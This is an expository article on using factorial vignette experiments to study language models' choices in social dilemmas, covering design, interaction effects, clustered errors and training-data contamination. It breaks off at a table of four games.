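# Factorial vignette experiments on how language models choose in social dilemmas

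## How a factorial vignette isolates a cause

A factorial vignette experiment tests which features of a situation change a decision. The researcher writes a short scenario, or vignette, that ends in a choice or a judgement, then produces many versions of it in which a few chosen features vary independently. When the researcher compares answers across the values of one feature, the other features average out, so the researcher can attribute a difference in the answers to that feature. Sociologists developed the method for human respondents, and researchers now also use it to learn what makes a language model cooperate, keep quiet or turn somebody in.

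A factor is a feature of the vignette that the experimenter varies, and its levels are the values it takes. For example, the factor closeness might have the levels stranger and friend. A cell is one combination of levels, with one level from each factor, so three factors with two levels each make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. When the vignette ends in a choice between helping others and looking after oneself, experimenters usually measure the cooperation rate, which is the share of answers that are cooperative.

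Many of these choices are social dilemmas. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) defines the term by two properties: each individual gains by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. The two-player case is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player then does better by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). But if both defect for this reason, each gets 1 when they could have had 3.

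The four payoffs are usually called temptation (T = 5), reward (R = 3), punishment (P = 1) and sucker (S = 0), as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) require T > R > P > S and also 2R > T + S, so that two cooperators earn more in total (6 here) than a defector and a victim do (5).

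Even with bare numbers, it is easy to change two things while meaning to change one. Raising R from 3 to 4 with the other payoffs fixed reduces the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator, T − R, from 2 to 1, but it also increases the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, R − P, from 2 to 3. If cooperation then rises, either change could be the cause. Gächter and colleagues found this ambiguity in most of the earlier experiments that varied payoffs in one-shot games. They built eight games in which temptation, the risk of exploitation and the gain from mutual cooperation varied independently. Across their experiments, with 1,993 participants, only the gain from mutual cooperation had a consistent effect. Temptation affected cooperation when each participant played a series of games, but had no significant effect when each played just one.

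Something that changes along with the intended factor and could explain the result is a confound. Factorial designs exist to pull confounds apart.

### Where the method came from

In 1926, Ronald Fisher argued for factorial experiments in agriculture, which vary several factors together. He reasoned that such a trial measures each factor's effect as precisely as a separate trial of the same size would, and can also show whether one factor's effect depends on another. He therefore thought the standard advice to test one factor at a time was wholly mistaken.

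Peter Rossi brought the idea into sociology. According to the reference entry *Factorial survey*, his dissertation adviser, Paul Lazarsfeld, had commented on the possibility of showing people descriptions of fictitious families. Rossi realized that he could construct fictitious people and families as an experimenter constructs treatments, by combining levels of different factors, and present them to survey respondents. Real people's education, occupation and income tend to be correlated, which makes their effects on judgements hard to separate. In *Complexity, Learning Effects and Plausibility of Vignettes in the Factorial Survey Design*, Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig write that the design can identify the effect of single factors that are often confounded in reality.

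Market researchers developed much the same technique in the early 1970s, called it conjoint analysis, and used it to work out which trade-offs buyers would make. Political scientists took it up late. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) gave them a reason to use it by stating exactly which causal quantity such an experiment estimates and under which assumptions. The paper called this quantity the average marginal component effect (AMCE).

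### Two ways of changing one feature at a time

Changing one feature at a time can mean either of two procedures. In the baseline procedure, the experimenter starts with one vignette and makes a separate edit to it for each feature. In the factorial procedure, the experimenter varies all the features independently and compares averages. The two procedures can give substantially different results.

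The following numbers are invented. A model reads a story in which it can share a scarce supply with another party or keep it. The stakes (how much there is to lose) are low or high, the other party is a stranger or a friend, and the choice is private or public within the story. The entries are cooperation rates in percent.

| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, stranger | 40 | 50 |
| Low stakes, friend | 70 | 72 |
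| High stakes, stranger | 20 | 50 |
| High stakes, friend | 66 | 72 |

The baseline procedure changes one factor at a time from the low-stakes, stranger, private cell, where cooperation is 40%. Raising the stakes lowers cooperation by 20 points, to 20%. Replacing the stranger with a friend raises it by 30 points, and making the choice public raises it by 10. An experimenter who stopped after these four vignettes would report that stakes matter twice as much as observability.

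Across all eight cells, the low-stakes cells average (40 + 50 + 70 + 72) / 4 = 58 and the high-stakes cells (20 + 50 + 66 + 72) / 4 = 52, so raising the stakes lowers the average by 6 points. The friend cells average 70 and the stranger cells 40, so closeness raises the average by 30 points. The public cells average 61 and the private cells 49, so observability raises it by 12 points, which is now twice the size of the stakes effect.

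Both figures for stakes are correct. Raising the stakes produces a 20-point drop with a stranger in private, a 4-point drop with a friend in private, and no change in public. The average of −20, −4, 0 and 0 is −6. The baseline procedure happened to start with a stranger in private, the only condition where stakes make much difference. But the average doesn't match the effect in any single condition.

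The two figures differ because the factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of another. The stakes effect averages −12 points in private and 0 in public, so stakes and observability interact by 12 points. It averages −10 points for strangers and −2 for friends, so stakes and closeness interact by 8 points. There is also a three-way interaction, because closeness changes the stakes effect by 16 points in private and not at all in public. Changing one factor at a time from a baseline cannot reveal these interactions. Adding up the separate effects would predict 40 − 20 + 30 + 10 = 60% for a high-stakes public choice about a friend, but the figure in the table is 72%.

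The factorial average is what statisticians call a main effect, and the AMCE is its general form. For each combination *c* of the other features, take the difference that the feature of interest makes, weight it by how common the combination is, and add up:

AMCE = Σ w(c) × [Y(high, c) − Y(low, c)]

With equal weights of one quarter this gives −6, but the analyst can choose other weights. Suppose seven encounters in ten are private ones with strangers and the other three combinations account for one in ten each. The average is then 0.7 × (−20) + 0.1 × (−4) = −14.4. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend equal weights unless there is a strong reason for others, and they warn that an analyst could pick weights that exaggerate a favoured effect. In a conjoint experiment proper, where the respondent picks one of two profiles, the average is also taken over the features of the other profile.

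The estimate depends on three assumptions. A respondent's answer to one vignette must not depend on the vignettes they see earlier or later. The order in which rival profiles appear must not affect the answer. The experimenter must assign the levels at random, giving every combination under study some chance of appearing. If each factor also varies independently of the others, the AMCE is the difference between two means, like the 52 − 58 above, and estimating it requires no theory of how respondents decide. With many factors, researchers usually estimate all the effects in one regression (a logistic one if the answer is yes or no).

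### Full, fractional and random designs

A full factorial design uses every cell. It is the cleanest design, but the number of cells grows quickly as factors are added. Ten factors with two levels each make 1,024 cells.

A fractional factorial design leaves cells out on purpose, and one can work out the price exactly. Suppose the budget allows only four of the eight invented vignettes, and the experimenter picks these:

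- high stakes, friend, public (72)
- high stakes, stranger, private (20)
- low stakes, friend, private (70)
- low stakes, stranger, public (50)

The four listed cells are balanced in that every level of every factor appears twice, but high stakes occur only with a friend in public or a stranger in private, and low stakes only with the other two pairings. The main effect of stakes and the interaction between closeness and observability are therefore measured by the same comparison. Statisticians call such effects aliased, and collecting more answers to the same four vignettes would not separate them. The stakes effect in these cells comes out as (72 + 20) / 2 − (70 + 50) / 2 = −14, whereas the other four cells would give (66 + 50) / 2 − (40 + 72) / 2 = +2. The true average, midway between the two, is −6, so the second estimate has the wrong sign.

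With more factors, a fraction of the combinations can separate the effects better. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), a vignette study on when writers should disclose their use of AI, used eight of the 16 combinations of four two-level factors. Its Resolution IV design keeps main effects from being confounded with two-way interactions, but the two-way interactions are still confounded with each other.

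When there are thousands of possible combinations, researchers often draw vignettes at random. Hainmueller and colleagues described imaginary presidential candidates by eight features, which allow 186,624 different profiles, and 311 respondents rated 3,466 of them. Most of the possible profiles never appeared, but each level of each feature appeared hundreds of times, which is enough to estimate main effects.

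Factorial surveys traditionally drew subsets of vignettes at random, as Atzmüller and Steiner (2010) note in *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research*. In *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research*, Steiner, Atzmüller and Su (2016) preferred systematic selection, because random subsets can confound effects by chance and reduce precision. They studied what Austrians consider a fair income for men and for women. One two-level factor (gender) and four three-level factors (education, experience, industry, parental leave) gave 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 vignettes, far too many for one sitting. So they divided the vignettes into 18 sets of nine, arranged so that differences between sets were confounded with some of the higher-order interactions but not with main effects or two-way interactions.

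Researchers also drop cells that make no sense. In an experiment on immigration, Hainmueller and colleagues ruled out research scientists with no college education. A comparison between scientists and less skilled workers can then average only over the education levels that both groups can have. In the extreme case, the groups share no levels. If every friend in the invented story were met in public and every stranger in private, the experimenter would see 72% against 30% and could not tell how much of the 42-point difference came from friendship and how much from the audience.

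Incidental details can also introduce confounds. Steiner and colleagues gave their fictional employees surnames to make them more lifelike, but they always paired the same nine names with the same nine occupations. They noticed only after the fieldwork that any effect of a name would look like an effect of the occupation. They thought the problem was negligible because none of the names suggested any of the nine jobs. It is still worth checking for in any vignette whose incidental details change along with its factors.

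### When the respondent is a language model

A model does not get tired, and the experimenter can present each vignette in a fresh session. Earlier vignettes then cannot affect later answers, as the method assumes, and the main practical reason for fractional designs largely disappears. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave four factorial surveys to people and to eleven models. One survey, on fair wages, has 1,296 vignettes. Each person rated eight of them, while each model rated all of them 400 times, giving 518,400 answers per model.

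A fresh session does not remove order effects. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 picked the option in one particular slot up to 91.67% of the time, and only averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt removed the bias. Researchers can treat the order of the options as another factor and cross it with the rest. Weeber and colleagues did something similar, running every rating scale with its labels in both directions. The model may also have seen a well-known story in training, and a fresh session does not erase that.

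Vignettes seem to lose one of their advantages when the respondent is a model rather than a person. Sociologists like the method partly because respondents who read about a whole person can't easily tell which feature is being studied, so they have less opportunity to adjust their answers to look good. In one of Weeber and colleagues' surveys, the respondent plays a landlord and rates, on a five-point scale, how likely an applicant is to get a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points below otherwise identical men who are not trans. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, rated them 0.18 points below, while the instruction-tuned version rated them 0.05 points above. Yet on a question-answering test of bias, the same tuned model leaned towards the stereotype in every category.

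Weeber and colleagues suspect that an explicit word such as "trans" triggers a response the model learned in later training. They did not test this directly, and their models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Still, the difference between the base and tuned versions suggests that a model can detect which feature is sensitive. Wording such as "friend" or "nobody will ever know" may be just as conspicuous in a social dilemma.

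Chance also affects the model's choice, because a language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and draws from them. A cooperation rate of 40% means that about 40 of 100 fresh sessions end in cooperation, so a single answer per vignette is a poor guide to that rate. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that researchers who take one sample per prompt may mistake random variation for an effect of the wording.

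Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against eliminating chance by setting the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, to zero. At temperature zero, a model that answers in one word always gives the likelier option. In the invented table, 40 and 20 would both become 0, and 70 and 66 would both become 100. The public cells were already equal, so the effect of stakes would disappear. With other numbers, a shift from 52% to 48% would become a shift from 100% to 0%. Zero temperature also does not guarantee identical answers. Didenko and colleagues cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at that setting produced 80 different texts.

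Repeating the question is the better remedy, but it is so easy that it leads to the most common statistical error in this field, counting a thousand answers to one vignette as a thousand scenarios. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) grants that repeated answers in fresh sessions may be independent draws from one model's output. But they are not independent participants, and counting them as such makes confidence intervals too narrow.

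Miller's way of putting this is to imagine the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If there are *n* questions with *K* answers each, the variance of the overall average is

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

Collecting more answers per question reduces only the part of the total variance that comes from variation within a question. In Miller's example, the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance within a question is 1/6. Collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

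The same figures show how large the error is. Didenko and colleagues give the survey statistician's formula for the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates a variance. It is 1 + ρ(m − 1), where *m* is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. In Miller's case ρ is 1/3. A thousand answers to a single vignette then have a design effect of 334, so they provide about as much evidence about scenarios in general as three independent answers. A thousand answers spread evenly over 20 vignettes provide about as much as 58.

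The size of ρ depends on the material. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) put 250 questions about brands to three models five times each and found that 83.8% of the variance was between combinations of model and question and 16.2% was between repeats. With ρ that high, a thousand answers to one question would provide little more information than a single answer.

The eight vignettes in the invented example all tell one story, but a reader will want to know whether the results hold for others. The experimenter therefore writes several stories, runs each through all eight cells, and computes the effect of stakes within each story. Suppose six stories have stakes effects of −14, −10, −6, −6, −2 and +2 points, from 1,000 answers per cell. The average is again −6. Pooling all 48,000 answers gives a standard error of about 0.45 points and a 95% interval from −6.9 to −5.1. Treating the six stories as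 six observations gives a standard error of 2.3 points and an interval from −11.9 to −0.1, which only just excludes zero. Adding six more stories would narrow this second interval, while another million answers to the same six would hardly narrow it.

Comparing levels within a story cancels out the general willingness to cooperate in that story. The effect itself still differs from story to story, which is why the interval is wide.

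In larger experiments, researchers seldom do this by hand. They compute clustered standard errors, which add a term to the ordinary variance for how far answers from the same cluster deviate in the same direction. Miller found that this roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34, because many of its questions concerned the same passages. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, accounts for clustering with a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters instead of single answers. Researchers can also use a regression that gives every scenario its own baseline, like one of those in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), a study of moral dilemmas. For the six stories above, the regression would also have to let the effect vary by story, because the effect differs between them.

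All of these methods need a fair number of clusters. Didenko and colleagues give about 50 as the conventional minimum for clustered standard errors. With few clusters, the usual intervals are too narrow. In the simulations of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian method that explicitly modelled the clusters matched its stated accuracy at every sample size.

Weeber and colleagues clustered their standard errors by vignette, which gives the wage survey 1,296 clusters and accounts for repeated answers to the same vignette. But all 1,296 vignettes use the same template, about one worker and one salary. The standard errors therefore account for the chance that particular combinations of features produce odd results within that template, but they don't measure how the results would change if the story were told differently.

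## Well-known stories with one detail changed

Even when an experimenter presents each vignette in a fresh session, a model may finish a story from memory if its training data contained the story or the answer that researchers published for it. Its answer then reveals little about how it handles the features that the experimenter varied. Researchers call this problem contamination. For social vignettes, they first debated it using false-belief stories, which psychologists have used since the 1980s to study when children develop a theory of mind, the ability to track what other people know, want and believe.

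In an unexpected-contents story, a container's label doesn't match its contents. Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label. The reader knows the bag holds popcorn but Sam doesn't, so she should expect chocolate. In an unexpected-transfer story, an object is moved while its owner is away. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box. When John comes home, he should look for the cat in the basket. The best-known version of this story involves two girls, Sally and Anne, and a marble.

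In both stories the correct answer differs from the facts, so anyone who tracks only where things are will get it wrong. But the correct answer is also always what the label says in one story, and where the object was first in the other. A model that has learned this pattern from many retellings can pass without tracking anyone's beliefs.

### Kosinski's tasks and Ullman's alterations

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave such stories to a series of language models and concluded that the newest ones could solve them. He assumed that the models had seen the classic versions in training, so he had a research assistant who did not know his hypothesis write 40 new tasks, 20 of each type. In the first version of his study, a GPT-3.5 model that he lists as GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 90% of them.

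In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) altered two of these stories, the popcorn and the cat, each in four ways that should change the answer. The last column gives the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to the original story's correct answer.

| Alteration | Answer now | Probability of the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
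| Sam cannot read | Not chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and Sam believes it | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | Box | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | Box | 97% |
| Mark phones John to tell him he will move the cat | Box | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | 99% |

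Ullman compares this to a machine that answers a hundred small multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be silly to average these results and credit the machine with 99% success, because the one failure suggests that it memorized a table.

But the failures depended on wording more than the table suggests. When asked what Sam, delighted to have found the transparent bag, loves eating, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn over chocolate by 58% to 36%. Ullman at first reported a failure on this question too, but later traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt, which had made chocolate the likelier answer. When he asked where Mark would look for the cat, instead of where Mark thinks it is, the old answer fell from 99% to 54%.

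Kosinski objected that a few alterations of two tasks cannot show how often a model fails. He also pointed out that a model might get the transparent containers wrong because it does not understand transparency. But he also made his own test stricter by adding three controls to each task in which the character's belief is true. In the controls for the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is in the bag. Each of the four stories also has a version with popcorn and chocolate swapped, and each of the eight versions comes with one question about the facts and one about the belief. A model solves the task only if it answers all 16 questions correctly, which someone guessing between two options would do once in 65,536 attempts.

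GPT-3-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) solved 90% of Kosinski's original tasks, 60% after he revised the stories on his reviewers' advice, and 20% after he added the controls. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, about the level of six-year-old children, solving 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the unexpected-transfer tasks. Ullman was therefore right about GPT-3.5, which failed most of the tasks once the controls were added, but the same argument does not explain away GPT-4's results.

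Kosinski thinks a model would need something like theory of mind to adapt a remembered solution to all the controls. That conclusion seems premature, because a model could instead learn that people who look inside or hear the truth give the true answer, and that everyone else says what is on the label. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter responding to the study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) likewise ask for tests of simpler explanations such as associative learning.

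### Recalled answers, misread edits and odd stories

None of Kosinski's controls for the popcorn story used a transparent container, and GPT-4 did badly with that change. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tested GPT-4 on 14 stories with transparent containers, running each story 20 times. It picked the right one of two foods only 20% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model was consistently favoring the food on the label.

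A model would do this if it recalled the answer to the original story, but also if it misread the edit. For example, the experimenter may write "transparent" to mean that the character knows what is inside, but the model may not draw that conclusion. A manipulation check tests whether the respondent understood a change as intended. Pi and colleagues in effect ran a series of these checks using minimal pairs, which are vignettes identical except for one edit.

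GPT-4's accuracy stayed at 20% when "transparent" was replaced with "see-through", and also when the story added that anyone can see inside the container. Accuracy rose to 40% when the character looks at the container after reading the label, and to 90% when she looks at it "and recognizes what is inside". The extra length did not cause the rise to 90%, because a sentence of nearly the same form, in which she recognizes what the label says, gave only 27%. When she "visualizes" the contents, accuracy was 56%.

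This suggests that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container knows what is in it. Pi and colleagues also argue against pure recall, since the edit that worked did not make the story more similar to the familiar one. Their results do not rule out a mixture of recall and failed inference, however, because the successful edit nearly states the answer, and an explicit statement might override a remembered answer.

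Changing a detail may also make a story odd. Few shops put a "chocolate" label on a clear bag of popcorn, and it is strange to mention that Sam reads the label if she can see the popcorn. In the story with glass and plastic containers, Ullman kept the sentence about John not knowing what happened while he was away, although John can now find out by looking. In the version about Mark, the same sentence covers both men, and a reader could take it as a hint that Mark doesn't know either.

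Giving the stories to people can help show whether the wording misleads. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave Ullman's kind of alterations to 757 people and to GPT models. The models did poorly, as before, but the people also failed on half of the alterations. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether the respondents had stuck to a familiar script or overlooked a physical fact such as transparency. Since people have a theory of mind, failure on those stories cannot show that a model lacks one. A model's failure on an alteration that people handle easily is much better evidence.

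Human answers also help experimenters compare published stories with new ones. Strachan and colleagues wrote new items with the same logic for each published test in their battery. On false-belief stories, people and models scored almost perfectly on both sets. On a test about tactless remarks, GPT-3.5 did worse on the new items while people did slightly better, so the new items were not harder in general. On a test about hints, both people and Llama 2 did better on the new items. Without the human scores, an experimenter could easily mistake a difference in difficulty for contamination, or miss contamination because the new items were easier.

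### BigToM: a template for what a character perceives

Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, built the controls into the stories from the start. Their test set, BigToM, uses a template with slots for what a character wants, perceives and believes, an event that changes the facts, and what the character might do next. GPT-4 filled each slot with a sentence. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Gandhi and colleagues combined the sentences into versions in which Noor sees the swap or misses it. Some versions state her original belief and others leave it out, and some replace the swap with an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play. Applying 25 conditions to 200 filled templates produced 5,000 items.

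A model that always names the oat milk would be right whenever Noor misses the swap and wrong whenever she sees it. Gandhi and colleagues therefore counted a correct false-belief answer as a success only if the model also answered the matching true-belief version correctly. By this standard, GPT-4 succeeded on 97% of the questions about what the character believes, or 90% when the story stated the character's original belief. On questions about what the character would do, it succeeded on 79%, or 90% when the story stated the original belief. It succeeded on only 40% of the questions that required inferring the character's belief from an action. People also found these questions hard, answering 82% of the true-belief versions and 72% of the false-belief versions correctly.

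Testing GPT-4 on stories that it wrote may be circular, so Gandhi and colleagues also tested it on a second set written by Claude 2. GPT-4 scored about the same on the second set, and higher than Claude 2 did.

They treat transparency differently from Ullman. They regard mistakes about transparent objects as mistakes about perception, not about beliefs, and report that GPT-4 improved when they added that the character can see through the object. Pi and colleagues found no improvement when they added the more general statement that anyone can see inside. The two groups used different versions of GPT-4, so the wording may not fully explain the difference in results, but an experimenter should probably state what the character herself can see.

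BigToM told a familiar plot in new sentences in 2023, but the set has been public since, so models may have trained on it. Ullman had foreseen this problem and declined to publish a systematic generator of altered stories because models could train on its output. In a footnote, he apologized that his own paper would probably have the same effect. *StorySim*, the program behind *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025), avoids reusing texts by generating new stories from a plan of who is where at each moment, though a model may still know the kind of plot.

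### How newer models do

Non-reasoning models from 2024 could still fail on altered stories. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues that varied who enters, leaves, communicates and moves objects. GPT-4o was correct 9% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was never correct. However, the stories came from a search for difficult ones, so these figures don't describe typical performance.

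*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, among others, and found that models that reason at length before answering were consistently more robust to changes in the prompt and the task. De Haan and colleagues wrote a new story for each of Ullman's principles, since newer models might have trained on his published versions. They attribute the robustness to the models finding the correct solution more reliably, not to a new form of reasoning about minds. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 had to plan actions that would give other agents particular beliefs, which is harder to do by completing a familiar text. It completed about 80% of the tasks, more than the human participants, but was more sensitive to context.

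Sahin and colleagues looked for the cause inside Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, by measuring how much each attention head (a component that carries information between parts of the text) contributed to its answers. They compared false-belief stories with two tasks that have the same structure but involve no beliefs. In one, a photograph shows where an object was before it moved. In the other, a line of Python code either copies a list, so the copy keeps its old values when the original changes, or gives the same list a second name, so the change appears under both names.

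Mostly the same heads detected the difference between old and current information in all three tasks. Across heads, the effects in the belief and code tasks correlated at 0.90. Sahin and colleagues also added the activity pattern from the code task to the model's processing of a belief story. The model's answer shifted in the expected direction, about three quarters as much as it did with the pattern from belief stories. A memorized ending to the Sally and Anne story would not explain this. However, the model may also use memorized material, and the experiment covered only three story templates.

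Even a model that can work out the answer may draw on published results. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a story about a violin, four coloured containers and a character who leaves the room. The researchers asked GPT-5 to predict people's answers. It predicted that 80–85% would choose the original container, but 59–71% did. Between 46% and 62% of its reasoning traces mentioned research findings, such as 80–90% of people choosing the original container in earlier studies. Those studies typically used two containers, so GPT-5 was applying their results to an experiment they did not fit.

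### Recognizing a social dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is at least as familiar as the Sally and Anne story. A model may recognize its name, the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, or the instructions of a particular experiment. Even a tag in the prompt that is familiar from safety tests may be enough. The model may also have learned the result from textbooks, which explain that defecting gives a higher payoff, or from experimental papers, which report that many people cooperate anyway. Recognition could therefore raise or lower the cooperation rate.

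Contamination is harder to notice in social dilemmas than in false-belief stories. A model that answers "chocolate" when the bag is transparent has made a mistake. But cooperation and defection are both reasonable answers to a social dilemma, so a remembered choice looks like any other.

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen a vignette before is to ask it which study the vignette comes from, or to give it the first half of the published instructions and compare its continuation with the original. This should happen in a separate session, because the question could change the model's choice. A long verbatim continuation is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, but failure to produce one is only weak evidence that it wasn't. The model may have learned a paper's result without being able to reproduce its instructions, or its developer may have trained it not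 to reproduce them. Whether the model names the game is also weak evidence, because a model that correctly analyses a new story about two suspects or two fishing fleets may well call it a prisoner's dilemma.

Experimenters can also write new vignettes or have a model generate new dilemmas. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier example based on Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter told people to give somebody electric shocks. To avoid the famous description, researchers changed the setting to a study of sleepiness and driving. An early GPT-3.5 model obeyed to the end in 75% of cases, compared with 65% of people in the original. The new setting makes verbatim recall unlikely, but a model could still recognize an authority figure demanding more and more harm. The change of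 setting might also affect obedience, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

### The same choice under 121 payoff tables

Another approach is to remove the familiar labels and numbers. Cera Palatsi and colleagues started from an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played one-shot games with random opponents. The options were named after colours instead of "cooperate" and "defect". Mutual cooperation always paid 10 points and mutual defection 5. Cooperating with a defector paid a whole number of points from 0 to 10, and defecting against a cooperator paid a whole number from 5 to 15. Every combination of these two payoffs was included, giving 11 × 11 = 121 games.

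Only 25 of these are strict prisoner's dilemmas. In another 25, cooperating earns a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and the rest include games where the best reply depends on the other player's choice. A model that gave the same memorized answer to every game would therefore produce the wrong pattern across the grid, even if its average matched the human average.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues gave the games to three small open models. People cooperated 48% of the time on average, compared with 40% for Llama 3.1 8B, 57% for Qwen2.5 7B and 72% for Mistral 7B. Only Llama reproduced the main features of the human pattern across the games. Qwen's average was almost as close to the human average as Llama's, but its pattern was quite unlike the human one. It mostly followed the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by switching alone. Mistral cooperated mainly when mutual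 cooperation paid at least as much as exploiting a cooperator.

Llama's match with the human data depended heavily on how the researchers obtained its answers. When they asked for just a label, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern appeared after they let the model write a longer answer, guided it through steps of reasoning, and used Qwen to filter out responses with faulty logic. Because the first result was so different, Llama was unlikely to be simply recalling the published figures. But the researchers could compare each procedure's results with the human data, and they made the best-matching model their main one, so the close fit is partly due to selection.

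A model can still recognize the structure of a game after researchers change its labels and payoffs, because it can compare the four payoffs and apply a textbook rule to any table. New payoffs change the game's incentives as well as its familiarity, so a different cooperation rate does not by itself show that the model had remembered the old game.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues then moved to payoffs outside the original grid and preregistered Llama's predictions for how people would play. No published human results existed for these games, so the model could not have memorized any, and its predictions were untested until somebody ran the games with people.

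### Experiments published after the training cutoff

Completed experiments that the model cannot have read avoid this difficulty. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants, for their *Nature* paper *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of such samples under each experimental condition, and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. In an earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects.

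The correlation remained high for the many studies that had not been published or publicly posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so recall of the specific results cannot explain it. In a second archive of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, but a correlation doesn't measure this. If the real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the predictions are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is still 1. Using a study from after the cutoff date also only prevents the model from having been trained on that study. A new experiment often resembles older ones, and a model trained on those may be able to roughly predict the result. Later models also have later cutoffs, so experimenters need new unpublished studies for each one.

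A model that can predict how people respond to a new experiment can also produce a human-looking pattern of choices in a social dilemma vignette it has never seen. If it helps a friend more readily than a stranger, it may be reproducing what it expects of people, and it might act differently as an agent with real tools. Checks for contamination can't show whether the model is imitating people or choosing as it would when acting, because neither requires it to remember a test item.

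Interactions may be harder to reproduce from general knowledge than main effects. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 published psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Experiments on people also detect interactions less reliably, so some of the interactions GPT-4 didn't reproduce may have been false positives in the original studies.

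## Five stories told over four games

The 121 games that Cera Palatsi and colleagues used had payoffs but no story. A vignette usually has both, and a model may respond more to the people in the story than to the payoffs. Pairing every story with every set of payoffs lets researchers measure the two effects separately.

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. Developers have long since replaced all three models, so the results are a poor guide to current ones. The design is still worth studying because later experiments share its main problem.

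In the experiment's five contexts, the model played a CEO meeting another CEO, a delegate at an international summit, an industry leader choosing an environmental policy, an employee competing with a teammate for promotion, or someone agreeing on a code of conduct with a friend. Crossing these contexts with four games gave 20 combinations. Each model answered each combination 300 times, for a total of 18,000 choices across models. Each prompt included instructions to think step by step but answer with a single letter, so the models could not write out their reasoning.

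### Four games from four numbers

All four games use the payoffs 10, 5, 3 and 2, and the options are always "C" (cooperate) and "D" (defect). T, R, P and S stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Order | A purely payoff-driven player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | T > R > P > S | defects |
| Snowdrift (chicken) | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | T > R > S > P | defects if the other is likely enough to cooperate |
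| Stag hunt | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 | R > T > P > S | cooperates if the other is likely enough to cooperate |
| Prisoner's delight (harmony) | 5 | 10 | 2 | 3 | R > T > S > P | cooperates |

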